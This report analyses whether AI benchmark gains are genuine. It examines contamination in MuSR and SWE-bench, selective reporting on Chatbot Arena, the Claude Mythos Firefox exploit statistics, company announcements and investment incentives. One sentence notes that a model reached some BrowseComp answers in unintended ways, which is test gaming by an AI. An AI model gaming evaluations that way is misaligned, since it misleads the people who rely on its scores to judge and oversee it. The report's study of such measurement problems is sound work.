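| MBPP, variants | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

Training on half of the MuSR puzzles raised scores by about 20 points on the other half too, so a researcher who retested this model with new MuSR puzzles would have found no drop and concluded that familiarity had not inflated the score. Only the results on a related test, a set of detective stories, suggest that the model had learned MuSR rather than how to reason. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation. Their control is weak, however, because Olmo 3 scores close to random guessing on the detective stories, so a modest improvement might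 not show. By contrast, training on variants of MBPP questions also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming test, by about 12 points, which looks like ordinary learning.

Duplicates of the puzzles caused the gain on MuSR. Training on passages that were similar in topic but not duplicates barely changed the score.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a number of variants they considered realistic. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with variants of 125 MuSR puzzles, four for each puzzle, and compared the result with a model trained only on ordinary examples. For all three models they tried, the version trained with variants scored 10 to 11 points higher on puzzles it had not trained on, although about 6 of Olmo's 11 points arose because the comparison version got worse during training. They had based the number of variants on MBPP, whose exercises are very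 common, and found no MuSR-like puzzles in the Olmo data they searched. The experiment therefore shows how much that many variants can raise scores, but real models may never have trained on so many for a test as unusual as MuSR. The researchers describe benchmark gains as "confounded (and so partially shallow)" and do not claim that they are "illusory".

Observational comparisons are less reliable than these experiments. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 finding that scores on the programming questions most and least similar to the training data differed by 32 to 62.5%. But Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems are more likely to have duplicates, so some of the gap would appear even if models memorised nothing.

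### Looking for familiarity in a model's behaviour

Outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models, so some researchers look for traces of it in the answers. In *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions. One copy of the model read each question and passed it on as faithfully as possible to a second copy, which answered without seeing the original. The researchers then replaced the faithful messenger with between one and nine messengers that deleted parts of the question, reworded it and added noise. Garbled questions should not produce better answers than faithfully relayed ones. If they do, Song and colleagues argue, the fragments have probably helped the model recall the test material.

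With eight garbled versions, 10 of the 12 models scored above their baseline. With other numbers of versions, between four and eight did. These counts are less striking than they look, because chance alone would put roughly half of the models above the baseline. With nine versions, about 25 of each model's 100 answers changed between right and wrong, so chance would typically move its score by about 5 points either way.

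The total across all models is harder to attribute to chance. With nine garbled versions, 180 answers changed from wrong to right and 116 from right to wrong. But nine versions can also fill one another's gaps, while nothing replaces a detail dropped by the single faithful messenger. The audit is suggestive at best without a test that separates this effect from memory, such as running nine faithful messengers or repeating the procedure on freshly written questions.

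Changing the questions drastically can also make them harder. Sharma and Chopra gave models the same 80 programming problems in Python, in JavaScript and in five obscure languages for which little public code exists. The best models solved all 80 in the two familiar languages, and no model solved more than about 11% in any of the obscure ones. Familiarity with Python obviously helps a lot. But the obscure languages are also designed to be hard (one has only eight commands), so human programmers would struggle too, and the 89-point drop reflects both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

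### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

The best-documented case of a test that companies abandoned because of familiarity shows the same mixture. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented 500 software repair tasks as a more reliable version of an earlier set. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks to remove unfair ones. In each task, the model receives a real problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code so that it passes the project's tests, which the model cannot see. Passing them does not guarantee that the project's maintainers would accept the change.

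By early 2026 almost every launch of a leading model included a score on this test, but the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. The most common fault was that the tests required a detail the task description never mentioned. In one case, many working solutions failed because they did not contain a function named "get_annotation".

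That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the test. Without inside knowledge or lucky guesses, a model could therefore score at most about 84%. The leading models were already close to that, which is enough to explain the slowdown near 80%.

OpenAI also noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the correct detail that the project had added it around that time. An experienced contributor to the project might have known this too, but programming skill alone would not have supplied it. The 31 tasks contributed 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score, which is a rough measure of how much familiarity with the projects added on the faulty tasks. Familiarity may have helped on sound tasks too.

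OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task to test directly for exposure. All three could reproduce the original repair, or exact wording from the description, for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled exact line numbers when given only a task's identifier. These examples show that the models had seen some of the test, but OpenAI published no count, so we can't tell how much this raised their scores. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

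Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to resist contamination. They took its public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, and bought private code from start-ups for a further set. Leading models solved about 23% of the public tasks, compared with over 70% on SWE-bench Verified. *Why machines will still not rule the world* cites this gap as evidence that the older score reflected training on the test "to a material degree", while accepting that some of it comes from harder tasks. GPT-5's results allow a rough estimate of how much each factor contributes.

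| Set of tasks | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified without its 161 smallest tasks, if GPT-5 solved all of those | about 63% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks, main results | 41.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public tasks, at most $2 per task | 25.9% |
| SWE-bench Pro, private start-up code | 15.7% |

The headline gap, from 74.9% to 25.9%, is 49 points. It is about 16 points smaller in the main results, for which Deng and colleagues mention no spending limit. Task size accounts for some of the rest. SWE-bench Verified includes 161 tasks that need only one or two changed lines, while every task in SWE-bench Pro needs at least ten, and the average is 107 lines across four files. Leaving out the smallest tasks could lower GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 12 points.

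That leaves at least 21 points for everything else, including other differences in difficulty, faulty tasks, different software around the model, and contamination. If contamination raised GPT-5's score by about as much as the 31 suspicious tasks raised GPT-5.2's, it explains 6 points, or roughly an eighth of the gap between 70% and 23%. The true share could be larger, but the gap is poor evidence for that.

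Private code is a cleaner test of familiarity, since the models are very unlikely to have trained on it. But Deng and colleagues attribute the low scores on private code to the difficulty of commercial code, and they do not say whether the $2 limit applied. GPT-5 scores 10 points lower on private tasks than on public ones if the limit applied, and 26 points lower if it did not.

SWE-bench Pro lasted no longer than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and stopped recommending it. Ganhotra dates the withdrawal to July 2026 and notes that by April OpenAI was already attaching a memorisation warning to its own SWE-bench Pro scores.

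The 80.3% is suspicious. AI agents working with a researcher classed 200 of the tasks as broken, and a separate panel of engineers classed 249 as broken. Some broken tasks are too lenient and let incomplete repairs pass. The first review found about 30 of these, and the second found 69. A model that passed every lenient task and every sound task would score 77% by the first review's count, or 75% by the second's. At least 4 or 5 points must therefore have come from tasks whose instructions were misleading or left out something the tests required. Lucky guesses may explain some of those points, and memory of the original code may explain the rest.

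This is a minimum, so it cannot show how much of the 57-point rise was familiarity. Deng and colleagues set aside 858 tasks from other projects, which they keep private so that someone can later check for overtraining on the public ones. Private test sets also saturate, but if the model that scored 80.3% did about as well on these tasks, most of the rise would be real skill at this kind of work.

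### New questions that people find easy

Retests with hard tasks lead to disputes about difficulty. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these disputes by writing new questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They gave 544 such questions to 18 models, and the best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. If familiarity with published questions accounted for most of what these models can do, their scores should have been far lower. But the researchers started from model failures that people had shared widely on social media, so developers may have trained on similar examples.

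The questions come in families of four close variants, so each family is a small retest. Kelly and colleagues also measured how often a model gets everything right across repeated attempts and variants. On that measure, the best five models averaged 85.8%. Much of the fall would occur even if errors were scattered at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then give four right answers in a row only 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time.

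Given four tries, the same five models succeeded on every family of questions. Their errors are therefore lapses, and no type of question in the test is beyond them. Most benchmarks measure what a model can do at least some of the time, but anyone who hands a model a long chain of steps without checking each one depends on what it does every time.

Each of 12 representative models succeeded on at least 98.5% of the families within four tries, but their consistency scores ran from 18.6% to 92.4%. Models could therefore become much more dependable while an ordinary leaderboard shows no progress, or keep setting records on hard tests while remaining unreliable on easy ones. Like other tests built from models' mistakes, this one overstates how often the models used to select its questions fail on easy questions in general. Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning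 helps much less there than it does on text.

### Whether rankings survive when scores do not

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *Training on the Test Task*, argues that critics expect the wrong thing of benchmarks, which are meant to rank models. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He explains their success by arguing that a ranking can be right even when every score is wrong. If familiarity adds 12 points to every model's score, for example, the ranking doesn't change.

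Results from image recognition support him. When Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on new photographs, the ranking stayed largely the same. Salaudeen and Hardt went further in *ImageNot* (2024). They built a collection as large as ImageNet but with very different categories, and trained the main model designs of the past decade on it. The designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

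But those image models had all learned from the same training photographs, so none had an advantage from its training data. Developers of language models choose their own training data, so familiarity with a test can help one model more than another. *Uncheatable Eval (2026)* cites research showing that overlap between training data and a test affects models unequally, but also that inflated scores don't necessarily change how the models rank. In the experiment by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, unequal practice did distort comparisons between old and new models. Hardt proposes giving every model the same practice before the test. This ranks models more fairly by how well they can learn a task, but customers use models as sold, without that added practice.

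Even a perfect ranking of models is little evidence of how fast they are improving. Suppose three successive models deserve scores of 40%, 44% and 48%, and familiarity adds nothing to the first, 16 points to the second and 32 to the third. The leaderboard shows 40%, 60% and 80%, which is the right order but a rise five times too large. The ImageNet retest is better evidence on pace because both the order of the models and the size of the gains carried over to new photographs. Claims about the pace of progress in language models need the same kind of evidence.

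### From one drop to a trend

A retest at a single date measures how inflated scores are at that date. Whether familiarity explains a rise depends on how the drop changes from one model to the next:

**gain on the old questions = gain on the new questions + change in the drop**

Suppose an older model scores 50% and a newer one 80%. If each loses 10 points on new questions, the newer model still leads by 30 points, and familiarity explains none of the rise. If the older one loses 2 points and the newer one 12, the lead falls to 20 points, and familiarity explains a third of the rise. The apparent rate of progress differs from the real one only if the drop changes from older to newer models. Esposito and Zhang's argument that contamination makes the two rates diverge therefore depends on such a change. If the drop shrinks, progress is faster than the scores suggest.

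Comparing two models' drops in score also helps when the new questions differ in difficulty from the old ones. If the new questions are slightly harder, both models lose points for that reason, and subtracting one drop from the other largely cancels the error. It cancels poorly when a score is near zero or 100%, because the score has little room to move.

The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity adds less to newer models' scores than to older models' scores. On ImageNet, the drop on new images shrank as models improved. GPT-6 Astra also lost fewer points than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI switched ExploitBench to newer software flaws, but Astra's drop is hard to interpret because it scored 100% on the first version. *Training on the Test Task* suggests the opposite trend, because newer models had apparently had more practice on the format than older ones.

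Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, looked for growing inflation without writing any new questions. AIME 2025, a mathematics exam, became public in February 2025, so only models released after that could have trained on it. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older set of competition problems, and added a term for models released after the exam:

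**log-odds(AIME) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × (1 if released after the exam, 0 if before)**

A positive γ would mean that later models do better on AIME than their general mathematical ability predicts. Across 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This is modest evidence against the idea that leaked exam questions drive the rise in mathematics scores, but it does not rule out a small effect. The test also cannot detect practice on competition mathematics in general, because that would raise both scores.

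A stronger test would run old and new models on the same fresh questions, as Recht and colleagues did with image models. This is possible for models whose weights are public, but outsiders can retest a closed model only until the company withdraws it from service.

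## Audits of company announcements: which results get published

Testing a model on new questions can show that it memorised a test, but not that the company ran twenty sound tests and published only the five its model won. Most claims about new models now reach the public through company blog posts and press releases, and the company decides which results to include.

### Choices behind a published score

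A company chooses which test results to publish. Suppose two models are equally good on average over 20 tests, and the gap between them on any one test has a standard deviation of 3 points. If the maker of one model publishes only the five tests where it does best against the other, it will appear to lead by an average of about 3.6 points.

The company also chooses which version of the model to use for each test. Developers often finish with several candidates, such as one that is better at conversation and another that is better at programming. Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that the results had been "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different tests (Branford and Kraft, 2026, *The Benchmark Trap*), so no customer could have got all of those scores from one model.

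Allowing more attempts can greatly raise a model's score. In one of its hacking tests, OpenAI runs a model 16 times on each challenge and reports the share of challenges it solves at least once in 12 attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would score about 72% under that rule.

The software around a model also affects its score. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.73% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, and 86.57% with several copies working together. The effect is far larger in GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results, 62.7% and 99.9%.

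Finally, companies choose which models to compare against and which of those models' scores to show. On CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, Anthropic reported 83% for its new Claude Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic reported 74% for the older model in a later document. If Mythos Preview's score stands, the improvement shrinks from 16 points to 9.

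These choices can be innocent. Customers also use models with good software around them. Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp scores slightly after finding that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways.

### The tests that companies show

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, measured how much companies' choices of benchmark differ. They recorded by hand every benchmark named in the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025, from 11 developers including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (38.5%) appeared with only one model. The most common benchmark, the mathematics exam AIME 2025, appeared in less than half of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter.

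Companies also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but companies presented it as one in only 53.7% of the announcements that used it. In others, they listed it under reasoning or the ability to act as an agent. Elon Musk's company xAI labeled it "Coding" in one release and "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another. Changing the label can make one programming result look like evidence of several different abilities.

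Developers had fully or partly written 36 of the tests they used in reporting their own models' results, and just over half of those 36 dated from 2025. OpenAI alone used ten of its own. A company that writes a test knows what its model is good at, though it may also write one because nobody else has tested a new ability.

Some of this variety is harmless. The releases include models that produce images, sound or video, and the maker of a text model has no reason to cite a video test. More than a quarter of the tests were published during 2025, so companies had only months to adopt them.

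Baack and colleagues conclude that benchmarks in announcements now work more as "flexible narrative devices" than as standard measurements. Their data support the claim that the benchmarks don't work as standard measurements, since a reader with two announcements often cannot compare the models. But the data cannot show that the announcements exaggerate progress. They cover only one year, which is too short to show whether companies have become more selective, and the study leaves out the longer technical documents in which companies report results that did not make the announcement. Working out how much the selection made each model look better would also require the scores on the omitted tests.

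### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Figures are available for one dispute about selective reporting, which concerns Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site's operators turn the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that some developers were testing many unreleased versions on the site at once, without having to publish the scores. Between January and March 2025, it counted 10 private versions from Google, 27 from Meta and none from university laboratories. Meta tested all 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. Another 16 Meta versions were running on the site's leaderboard for image tasks.

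To measure the benefit of private testing, the researchers entered two identical copies of a small model on the leaderboard. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and made the models used in these experiments.

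LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024, that any developer could run them, and that it publishes only the score of the publicly released version. It also pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error.

LMArena objected most sharply to a simulation in which private testing raised a model's score by a large amount. The simulation relied on an assumption about how widely the versions' scores would vary, which LMArena called arbitrary. The paper also gives two different results for the simulation, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, fading towards zero as new votes came in.

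### Picking the best of N

A short calculation helps to judge these figures. Suppose a developer tests N equally good versions, and chance alone spreads their scores around the true value μ with standard deviation σ. If the developer publishes the highest, the expected score is

**expected best score = μ + σ × m(N)**

where m(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. For ten versions it is about 1.54.

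| Versions tested (N) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(N) | 0 | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.51 |
| Points gained if σ = 10 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 22 | 25 |

The margins of error on the identical copies were about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95% ranges, σ is about 10, and two copies would differ by 11 points on average. A gap of 17 is therefore unremarkable, as LMArena said, but a developer who publishes the higher score still benefits from the error. LMArena's figure of an 11-point gain from 50 tests implies a σ of about 5, which is reasonable because more votes make each score more precise. For luck alone to produce a 100-point gain from ten versions, σ would have to be 65, which is far too large.

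An advantage could still arise if the versions really differ, as Cohere's larger pair may have done. The developer then chooses a version that Arena voters do prefer, so new votes will not remove the advantage. LMArena regards this as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model, but the best model for Arena voters may not be the best for other purposes. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena conversations, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI rather than human voters.

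The Arena's operators promised that if a developer tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as provisional until it had collected 2,000 new votes. This should correct for lucky scores, but it does not address the blogger Simon Willison's complaint that outsiders cannot see how a company's typical attempt performs because the scores of withdrawn versions stay unpublished. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score and limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time.

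Picking the best version raises the level of a company's scores, but it bends the trend only if the picking intensifies. For two successive models,

**published rise = true rise + σ × [m(N₂) − m(N₁)]**

If a company tests ten versions at every launch, the last term is zero. Moving from one version to ten produces a one-time gain of about 15 points on the Arena. To gain another 15 points, the company would need to test almost 600 versions. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for a rise that continues over many generations.

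Selective publication explains even less of the rise on large tests. On the 2,500 questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a model's score varies by chance between runs with a standard deviation of at most one point. Publishing the best of 100 runs would therefore add no more than 2.5 points, while the record rose by 66. Chance matters more on small tests such as the 41 private problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, where the best of ten runs could gain up to 12 points. Even if every company reports its results scrupulously, a chart of record scores still involves more selection over time, because each record is the best result from all the models on the market and their number keeps rising.

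### Claude Mythos and the Firefox test

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Supporters of that decision repeated the statistic that the model had turned bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.6.

The figures come from the system card, the technical document that accompanied the model. Anthropic took 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and gave each model five attempts at each group, or 250 attempts per model. An attempt counted as a full success if the model could run code of its choosing, and as a partial success if it gained some control. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72.4% of attempts (181) and Opus 4.6 in 0.8% (two).

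One critic objected that people were repeating the comparison without its conditions. The test used Firefox's JavaScript engine in a simplified setting that lacked some of the real browser's important defences. Nearly all the successes also relied on the same two bugs, which Mozilla, Firefox's maker, had already fixed. Without those bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

Anthropic disclosed all of this in its system card: the absence of defences, the use of the same two bugs in almost every successful attempt, and the repeat test without those bugs. Most of the selection happened later, when other people repeated only one of the several numbers.

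The test conditions change what the 72% means. A model could choose any bug in the set, whichever group of crashes it began with. Mythos Preview nearly always chose the same two, so the 250 attempts were close to a single task repeated 250 times. They show that the model is reliable once it has a suitable bug, but are much weaker evidence of how many kinds of bug it can exploit. Anthropic counted four, compared with one for Opus 4.6.

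But the 4.4% is also just one of several figures. If partial successes count, removing the two bugs widened the gap between the two models, because Mythos Preview's rate barely changed, from 84.0% to 85.2%, while Opus 4.6's fell from 15.2% to 7.6%.

Later tests addressed the objection about missing defences. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on two sets of already fixed bugs that mainly university researchers had assembled. One set, ExploitBench, leaves the standard defences of Chrome's JavaScript engine switched on. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, though ExploitBench's makers checked the records. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own test, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and described it in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

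| Test | Who ran the models | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, full success | Anthropic | 0.8% | 72.4% |
| Firefox, full or partial success | Anthropic | 15.2% | 84.0% |
| Firefox without the two bugs, full or partial | Anthropic | 7.6% | 85.2% |
| ExploitGym, solved with the intended bug | Anthropic | 15 of 898 | 157 of 898 |
| ExploitBench, full success | Anthropic | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
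| Simulated network attack, average progress | AI Security Institute | 16 of 32 steps | 22 of 32 steps |

Mythos Preview scores higher than the older model in every row, but its score is 90 times the older model's in the first row and 1.4 times in the last. Ratios become huge when the older model scores near zero, so a company or commentator can make a comparison dramatic by choosing a test of that kind. The test in the last row is also limited, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

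Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests and put Mythos Preview roughly 7 months ahead of the existing trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. That is a real jump, but much smaller than "72% against 1%" suggests. The estimate also relies on company figures, since Epoch AI attributes much of the lead to four tests, and Anthropic ran the model on three of them.

The case for a leap in finding bugs, a separate skill from exploiting them, is weaker. Mozilla said early access to Mythos Preview helped it find 271 vulnerabilities before the release of Firefox 150, according to Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026). But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for bugs, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same bugs with that much use. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, which is heavily checked software that other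 AI tools had already searched.

Part of the disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because two versions shared the name. An early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much better. People who said Mythos Preview was nothing special were sometimes right, because they meant the early version.

### Muse Wonder and the choice of version

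Meta's launch of Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full on 12 October 2026 could cause the same confusion. Meta reported a score of 79.0 on the programming test DeepSWE, against 74 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Huxiu's *Meta发布Muse Wonder后实测翻车* (2026). It also claimed a lead on SWE-Marathon, where the rival models ran inside different agent software, OpenAI's in Codex and Anthropic's in Claude Code. That test compares whole products, so Meta's lead may come partly from the software.

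Outside testers then asked Muse Wonder to make an animated lava lamp. It failed, and critics accused Meta of training the model for the tests, though one failure is weak evidence of that.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index provides a broader check. Chen (2026), in *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*, gives its scores just after the launch:

- Claude Opus 5.5: 58
- Muse Wonder Full: 56
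- Claude Sonnet 5.5: 56
- GPT-6 Astra: 53

This puts the Full version close to the top, 2 points behind the model that Meta claimed to beat at programming. Both results can be true, because the index covers much more than programming. But only subscribers to Meta's coding product can use Muse Wonder Full. Developers who build on Meta's models get plain Muse Wonder, which Artificial Analysis scored at 44 in November. If both scores come from the same edition of the index, plain Muse Wonder is 12 points behind the Full version.

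When comparing scores, the edition of the index matters as much as the version of the model. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) gave Meta's April model a score of 52. A later list in OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* gives the same model 43, presumably because Artificial Analysis had made the index harder. GPT-6 Astra likewise went from 61.2 in OpenAI's September announcement to 53 in Chen's October list. The index had reached its fifth edition by late October, when Lambert (2026) reviewed it in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*.

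Within the edition that OODA Loop reports, Meta's models rose from 43 to 54 over three releases in four months. Anyone who compares April's 52 with November's 44 will think that the models got worse. This careless comparison hides progress, whereas sceptics usually suspect such comparisons of exaggerating it.

### The trend in outsiders' results

Scores still rise steeply when companies aren't involved in running the tests. No model could complete the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, under the same 50-million-token limit the institute gave every model on those tasks. The institute estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all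 cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have exceeded the faster rate, though it is unclear whether this is a new trend or a single jump.

Epoch AI's own runs on FrontierMath Tier 4 had shown a sixfold rise before OpenAI announced Astra's result. On ARC-AGI-3, even the test foundation's lower figure for Astra is about eight times what OpenAI reported for the previous model. Selective reporting can change who appears to lead and by how much, but it does not account for gains of this size.

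Few tests are independent in every sense, though. With ExploitGym, outsiders wrote the questions but the company ran the model. On Chatbot Arena, strangers cast the votes, but developers decided which version's score would appear. Outside mathematicians wrote FrontierMath's questions with funding from OpenAI. Branford and Kraft add that OpenAI and Epoch AI kept this arrangement secret until OpenAI launched its o3 model, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

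The secrecy was a serious failing, but they go too far in saying that the deal "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". An earlier OpenAI model had no advantage on the problems that the company could see.

Auditors' dependence on companies for access is harder to avoid. Meta let Artificial Analysis test Muse Spark before its release, and a firm whose business relies on publishing scores on launch day has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies that grant early access. The damage is limited when a model is on general sale, since anyone can buy access and check the result within days.

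No such check exists for a restricted model. Anthropic decided who could test Mythos Preview, and even a tester with good access may be unable to share what it learns. For example, the evaluation group METR based part of its October 2026 judgement of Anthropic's monitoring on examples that the public cannot see. If companies admit testers only when they expect a good result, independent scores are biased by the same selection as the companies' own scores.

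*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes running AI tests like university entrance exams. Models would answer secret questions in identical, sealed conditions, and the organisers would log every answer and replace some of the questions each round. This would remove most of a company's choices about attempts, software and rivals. But companies would still choose whether to enter their models, and could hold back any they expected to do badly.

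## Records of investment: past AI booms and the present one

Companies benefit most from flattering benchmark scores when investors are deciding where to put hundreds of billions of dollars. According to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta will spend more than $720 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, nearly three times as much as two years earlier. It is reasonable to suspect that this money explains much of AI's apparent rate of progress.

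### Four routes from money to apparent capability

Investment can make AI look more capable in four ways, and only the first improves the models. It pays for computing power and for researchers to use it, and models trained with more computing power can usually do more. It also pays for more laboratories and more releases, so someone announces a record more often. It increases the reward for publishing a favourable score. Finally, it leads to very high valuations, which people then take as evidence that the models are good.

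More releases would bring more records even if nothing improved. Suppose models come out one after another, all equally good on average, with scores that differ only by chance. The tenth model is no more likely than the other nine to have the highest score so far, so it sets a record one time in ten. Over n releases,

**expected number of records = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n**

Without any progress, 70 releases would produce about 4.8 records on a single test by chance, and 140 would produce 5.5. Baack and colleagues counted 139 releases and 231 benchmarks in 2025. If every model took every test, doubling the releases from 70 to 140 would add about 160 records across those benchmarks, but records on each test would become steadily rarer. More releases can therefore explain frequent announcements of records, but not a best score that keeps rising in large steps.

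Companies clearly think investors care about rankings. In February 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the company planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year. Later in the same remarks, he said that its models led three of LMArena's leaderboards (Alphabet, *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, 2026).

People who make tests have no matching incentive to keep them valid. Esposito and Zhang describe a private test maker who invests an amount I in a benchmark of validity B. Society gains V from that validity, but the test maker receives only a fraction α of the gain, and stops investing when

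**α × V′(B) × ∂B/∂I = C′(I)**

The left side is the maker's return on a little more investment, and the right side is the cost of that investment. Suppose $1 million of new questions would save buyers and investors $5 million by preventing bad decisions, but the maker could recover only 10% of that in fees. The maker would lose $500,000 by writing them. Esposito and Zhang assume that α is below 1 and do not measure it. Outside funding can fill the gap, but it may come from a company with a stake in the scores, as it did when OpenAI funded FrontierMath.

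Valuations are the least direct evidence of ability, as Anthropic's accounts show. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus for a planned sale of shares. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year. Of that, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge, because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable. This was one of the largest half-year losses on record, and most of it came from investors valuing the company more highly. Neither the loss nor the higher valuation measured what Claude can do.

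### The loop, and what would break it

These routes can reinforce one another. A company publishes high scores, investors fund a larger training run, and the new model scores higher still. Some of each rise is real, but some may come from tuning and selective reporting, which help raise the next round of funding just as well.

The loop would break if extra computing power stopped improving the scores, or if investors stopped accepting scores and asked for profits. It could also break for reasons unrelated to the models, such as higher interest rates or a shortage of electricity or building permits.

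A company that earns enough from customers no longer has to impress investors to pay for computing. Anthropic seems to be moving in that direction. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that for every dollar the company spent on computing infrastructure, it took in roughly 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and about $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026.

### Three earlier disappointments

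Past booms are useful mainly because we can check what the technology could do before, during and after them.

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI. His 1973 report concluded that the field had not delivered what its researchers had promised. Methods that worked on small problems failed on realistic ones because the number of possibilities to search grew explosively. Funding then stopped at all but a few British universities. By that time Freddy, a robot at the University of Edinburgh, could pick wooden parts out of a heap and assemble a toy car. The cuts did not reduce this ability, but Freddy had never been able to work outside its laboratory, even when optimism about AI was higher.

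Progress continued where researchers still had money. Stanford researchers, unaffected by the British cuts, built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics by applying hundreds of if-then rules collected from specialists. In a blinded trial published in 1979, experts judged its prescriptions for meningitis acceptable 65% of the time, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five faculty specialists.

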